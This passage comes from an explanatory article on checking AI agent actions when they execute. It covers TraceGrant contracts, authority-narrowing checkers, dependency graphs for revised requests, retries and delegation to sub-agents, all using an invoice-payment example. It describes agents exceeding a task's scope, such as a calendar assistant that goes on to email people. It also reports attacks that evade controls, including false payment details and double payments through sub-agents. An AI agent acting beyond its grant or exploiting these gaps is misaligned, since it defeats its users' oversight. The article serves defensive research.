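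For the invoice, the contract would require the agent to read the invoice, read the purchase order, compare the totals and pay. The obligation to pay stays inactive until the other three are complete, and the budget allows one payment. When the agent proposes the payment, code confirms that the account number came from the supplier records and issues a single-use certificate for that exact call. Afterwards, TraceGrant compares what the tool did with the certificate, so a failed payment cannot count as a finished task.

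Liao and colleagues submitted 82 unauthorised calls directly to the controller, including calls out of order, calls with arguments from the wrong source, and repeated calls. The controller rejected all of them. With the same contract but no checks during the run, it rejected 11.4% of the calls and none of the repeats. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 9.64% to zero over 949 cases, while the task completion rate without an attack fell from 85.28% to 80.71%.

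Attackers who knew the design succeeded in two of 100 attempts. In both, a file that the user had told the agent to rely on contained false payment details, and in one the contract had also left the recipient unrestricted. Commit-time authorisation cannot detect a false value in a trusted source either. If Acme's record had listed a fraudster's account from the start, all five conditions would have held. TraceGrant would probably also miss the change of bank at noon on Monday, because it relies on values it accepted earlier, and Liao and colleagues do not describe it reading the source again before the call runs.

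A different failure arises when each step is permitted but the sequence goes beyond the task. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find free meeting slots in a calendar. The assistant then searches related emails and sends a message proposing a new time. Company rules let it use all three tools, so checking each call separately would not reveal the problem.

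Their checker gives every accepted step a record of the authority that remains for the next. Let *B*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of actions still allowed after step *i*, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> the set that step *i* can justify. Then

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub>,

with similar rules for resources and purposes. The remaining authority can shrink but never grow, and a refused step cannot support a later one. Reading the calendar justifies working out free slots and nothing in the inbox.

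In a test set built around its own rules, the checker blocked all 1,008 workflows that it should have blocked, while the best simpler method missed 509. The perfect score mostly confirms that the code follows its specification. On plans that a language model wrote without access to the rules, the checker blocked 207 of 223 unauthorised steps (92.8%), compared with 68.8% for the best alternative. The prototype requires each step to build on a single earlier one, so it can refuse a harmless summary of two reports. It would probably also refuse the invoice payment, which depends on both an invoice and a purchase order.

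### When the user changes part of the request

Users also change their minds. A controller that keeps every earlier approval may act on instructions the user has replaced, while one that cancels them all makes the user approve the same things again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cancels only the approvals that depended on what the user changed.

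They store the user's instructions, facts from trusted sources, and conclusions drawn from both as points in a graph. An arrow runs from each point to whatever relies on it. If Δ is the set of points that a new instruction changes directly, the controller reconsiders

*I* = Δ ∪ Reach(Δ),

where Reach(Δ) contains everything that can be reached by following arrows from Δ. In their example, a user books flights for two passengers and then changes the second one's date. The second passenger's flight and price need checking again, and the first booking is unaffected. If the new fare is $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the controller asks only about that limit. For the invoice, a revised purchase order of £1,900 would cancel the comparison of totals and the approval to pay, but the controller would not have to verify Acme's account again.

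Wang and colleagues tested the method with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks. The number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 out of 492, compared with agents that only had the policy in their prompt. They also built a test in which permissions and facts changed repeatedly and the user would answer only a limited number of questions:

| Method | Safe completion with 4 answers | Safe completion with 16 answers |
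|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old approval | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Start the approval again | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Cancel all authority after a change | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Cancel only what depended on the change | 91.7% | 100.0% |

Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases, which the other figures imply is three-quarters of the total. The methods that started again were safe but ran out of user answers. Asking users more often is also a problem because people read requests less carefully as the number grows. However, the users in both tests were simulated, and developers had to specify by hand what depends on what, so a missing dependency would leave an outdated approval in force.

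### Retries

After a timeout, the approval is still live, the account is still correct and the request still matches, so a second attempt could pass all five conditions even if Acme already has the money. Santos-Grueiro notes that commit-time authorisation does not by itself use up an approval. The policy has to make the approval single-use or require the invoice to be still unpaid.

TraceGrant uses up its certificate when it sends the call, and any retry needs a new decision within the remaining budget. This prevents a double payment, but if the failed attempt counted against a budget of one, it could also block a legitimate retry. In the stress tests, TraceGrant completed 80% of legitimate recoveries, so strict counting doesn't have to block most of them.

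Giving each payment a unique key, as Dhuri's rules file required, is the better solution if the service supports it. A request with a new key is a new payment and needs its own approval. The controller should still repeat the checks before a retry, since Acme's bank details could change between attempts.

### Delegation to other agents

An agent may pass part of its task to a sub-agent, which should never receive more authority than its parent has. In Progent's terms, the sub-agent's grant must narrow its parent's.

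Zhang and colleagues' checker enforces limits on who may receive authority, whether they may pass it on, and through how many levels. It takes these limits from the original grant and the controller's records and ignores what an agent claims about its own delegation.

When a permission has a limited number of uses, sub-agents that share it must draw on one counter. Narrowing each sub-agent's permissions is not enough. If the parent may make one payment and gives that permission to two sub-agents, neither holds more than the parent, but without a shared counter they can together pay Acme twice. Cancellation must also reach every sub-agent, which is why the fifth condition is needed. Under that condition, a payment prepared by a cancelled sub-agent no longer has an allowed path, even if the payment itself is unchanged.

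There is less evidence on delegation than on single agents. Zhang and colleagues' constructed workflows include delegation violations, and one of Santos-Grueiro's two coding tasks used a sub-agent, but neither study measured the effect of delegation separately.

### What the later check costs

Checking an approval when the action runs takes little computing time. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking the approval, issuing a reservation and using it up with the write took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds in total, depending on the setup. TraceGrant adds more overhead because it needs an extra model call to write the contract and gives the agent more to read. With TraceGrant, tasks on AgentDojo took 32% longer and used 37% more tokens.

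A larger obstacle is that the service carrying out the action has to take part in the check. Santos-Grueiro controlled the services in his tests, but a company cannot rewrite its bank's software. If the bank accepts only an ordinary payment request, the controller can check the approval immediately before sending the request, which reduces the delay between the check and the payment but does not eliminate it.

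The system also has to store approvals, version numbers, budgets and used reservations outside the model's context, where the agent can't lose or rewrite them. These records must survive a crash, because losing the record of a used reservation could allow a second payment. Zhang and colleagues kept their records only in memory, and Santos-Grueiro's proofs do not cover recovery from a crash.

Stricter checks also block more harmless actions. In the LangChain tests, an approval depended on the version of a whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. Agents also sent two approved writes together, and the first invalidated the second by changing the version. When 16 processes tried to update the same record at once, only one succeeded. Tying approvals to the relevant facts avoids many of these refusals. In a separate test, checks tied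 to a service-wide counter refused all nine harmless changes, while checks limited to the facts behind each action allowed all nine. The approval for Acme's payment should depend on Acme's account number and any dispute, so that a new phone number in its record doesn't delay the payment.

### Which effects justify it

A long wait makes an approval much more likely to be out of date when the action runs. Suppose a supplier changes banks once every three years on average. If a payment waits three days, the chance that the supplier changes banks in that time is about 0.27%. If the payment runs within a second, the chance is about one in 95 million. These averages don't apply to an attacker who can choose when to alter a record, so a short wait protects less against deliberate interference than against ordinary changes.

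Commit-time checks are easiest to justify for actions that are hard to reverse and depend on facts other people can change. Examples include making payments, releasing software to customers, deleting shared data, giving someone access, and sending confidential documents. A local edit that version control can undo rarely needs more than the check made when the agent proposes it. Reading is a harder case because nobody can take back information once the agent has it, so the controller has to decide before the data leaves the service.

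Nobody has measured how often approvals go out of date in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro and, separately, Zhang and colleagues say that their tests do not estimate this, and Wang and colleagues say the same of the changes they constructed. To measure this, a company could start by recording the facts each approval relied on and logging whether they had changed by the time the action ran, without blocking any actions. People would then need to review a sample of the changes, since many would be harmless, such as a new phone number.
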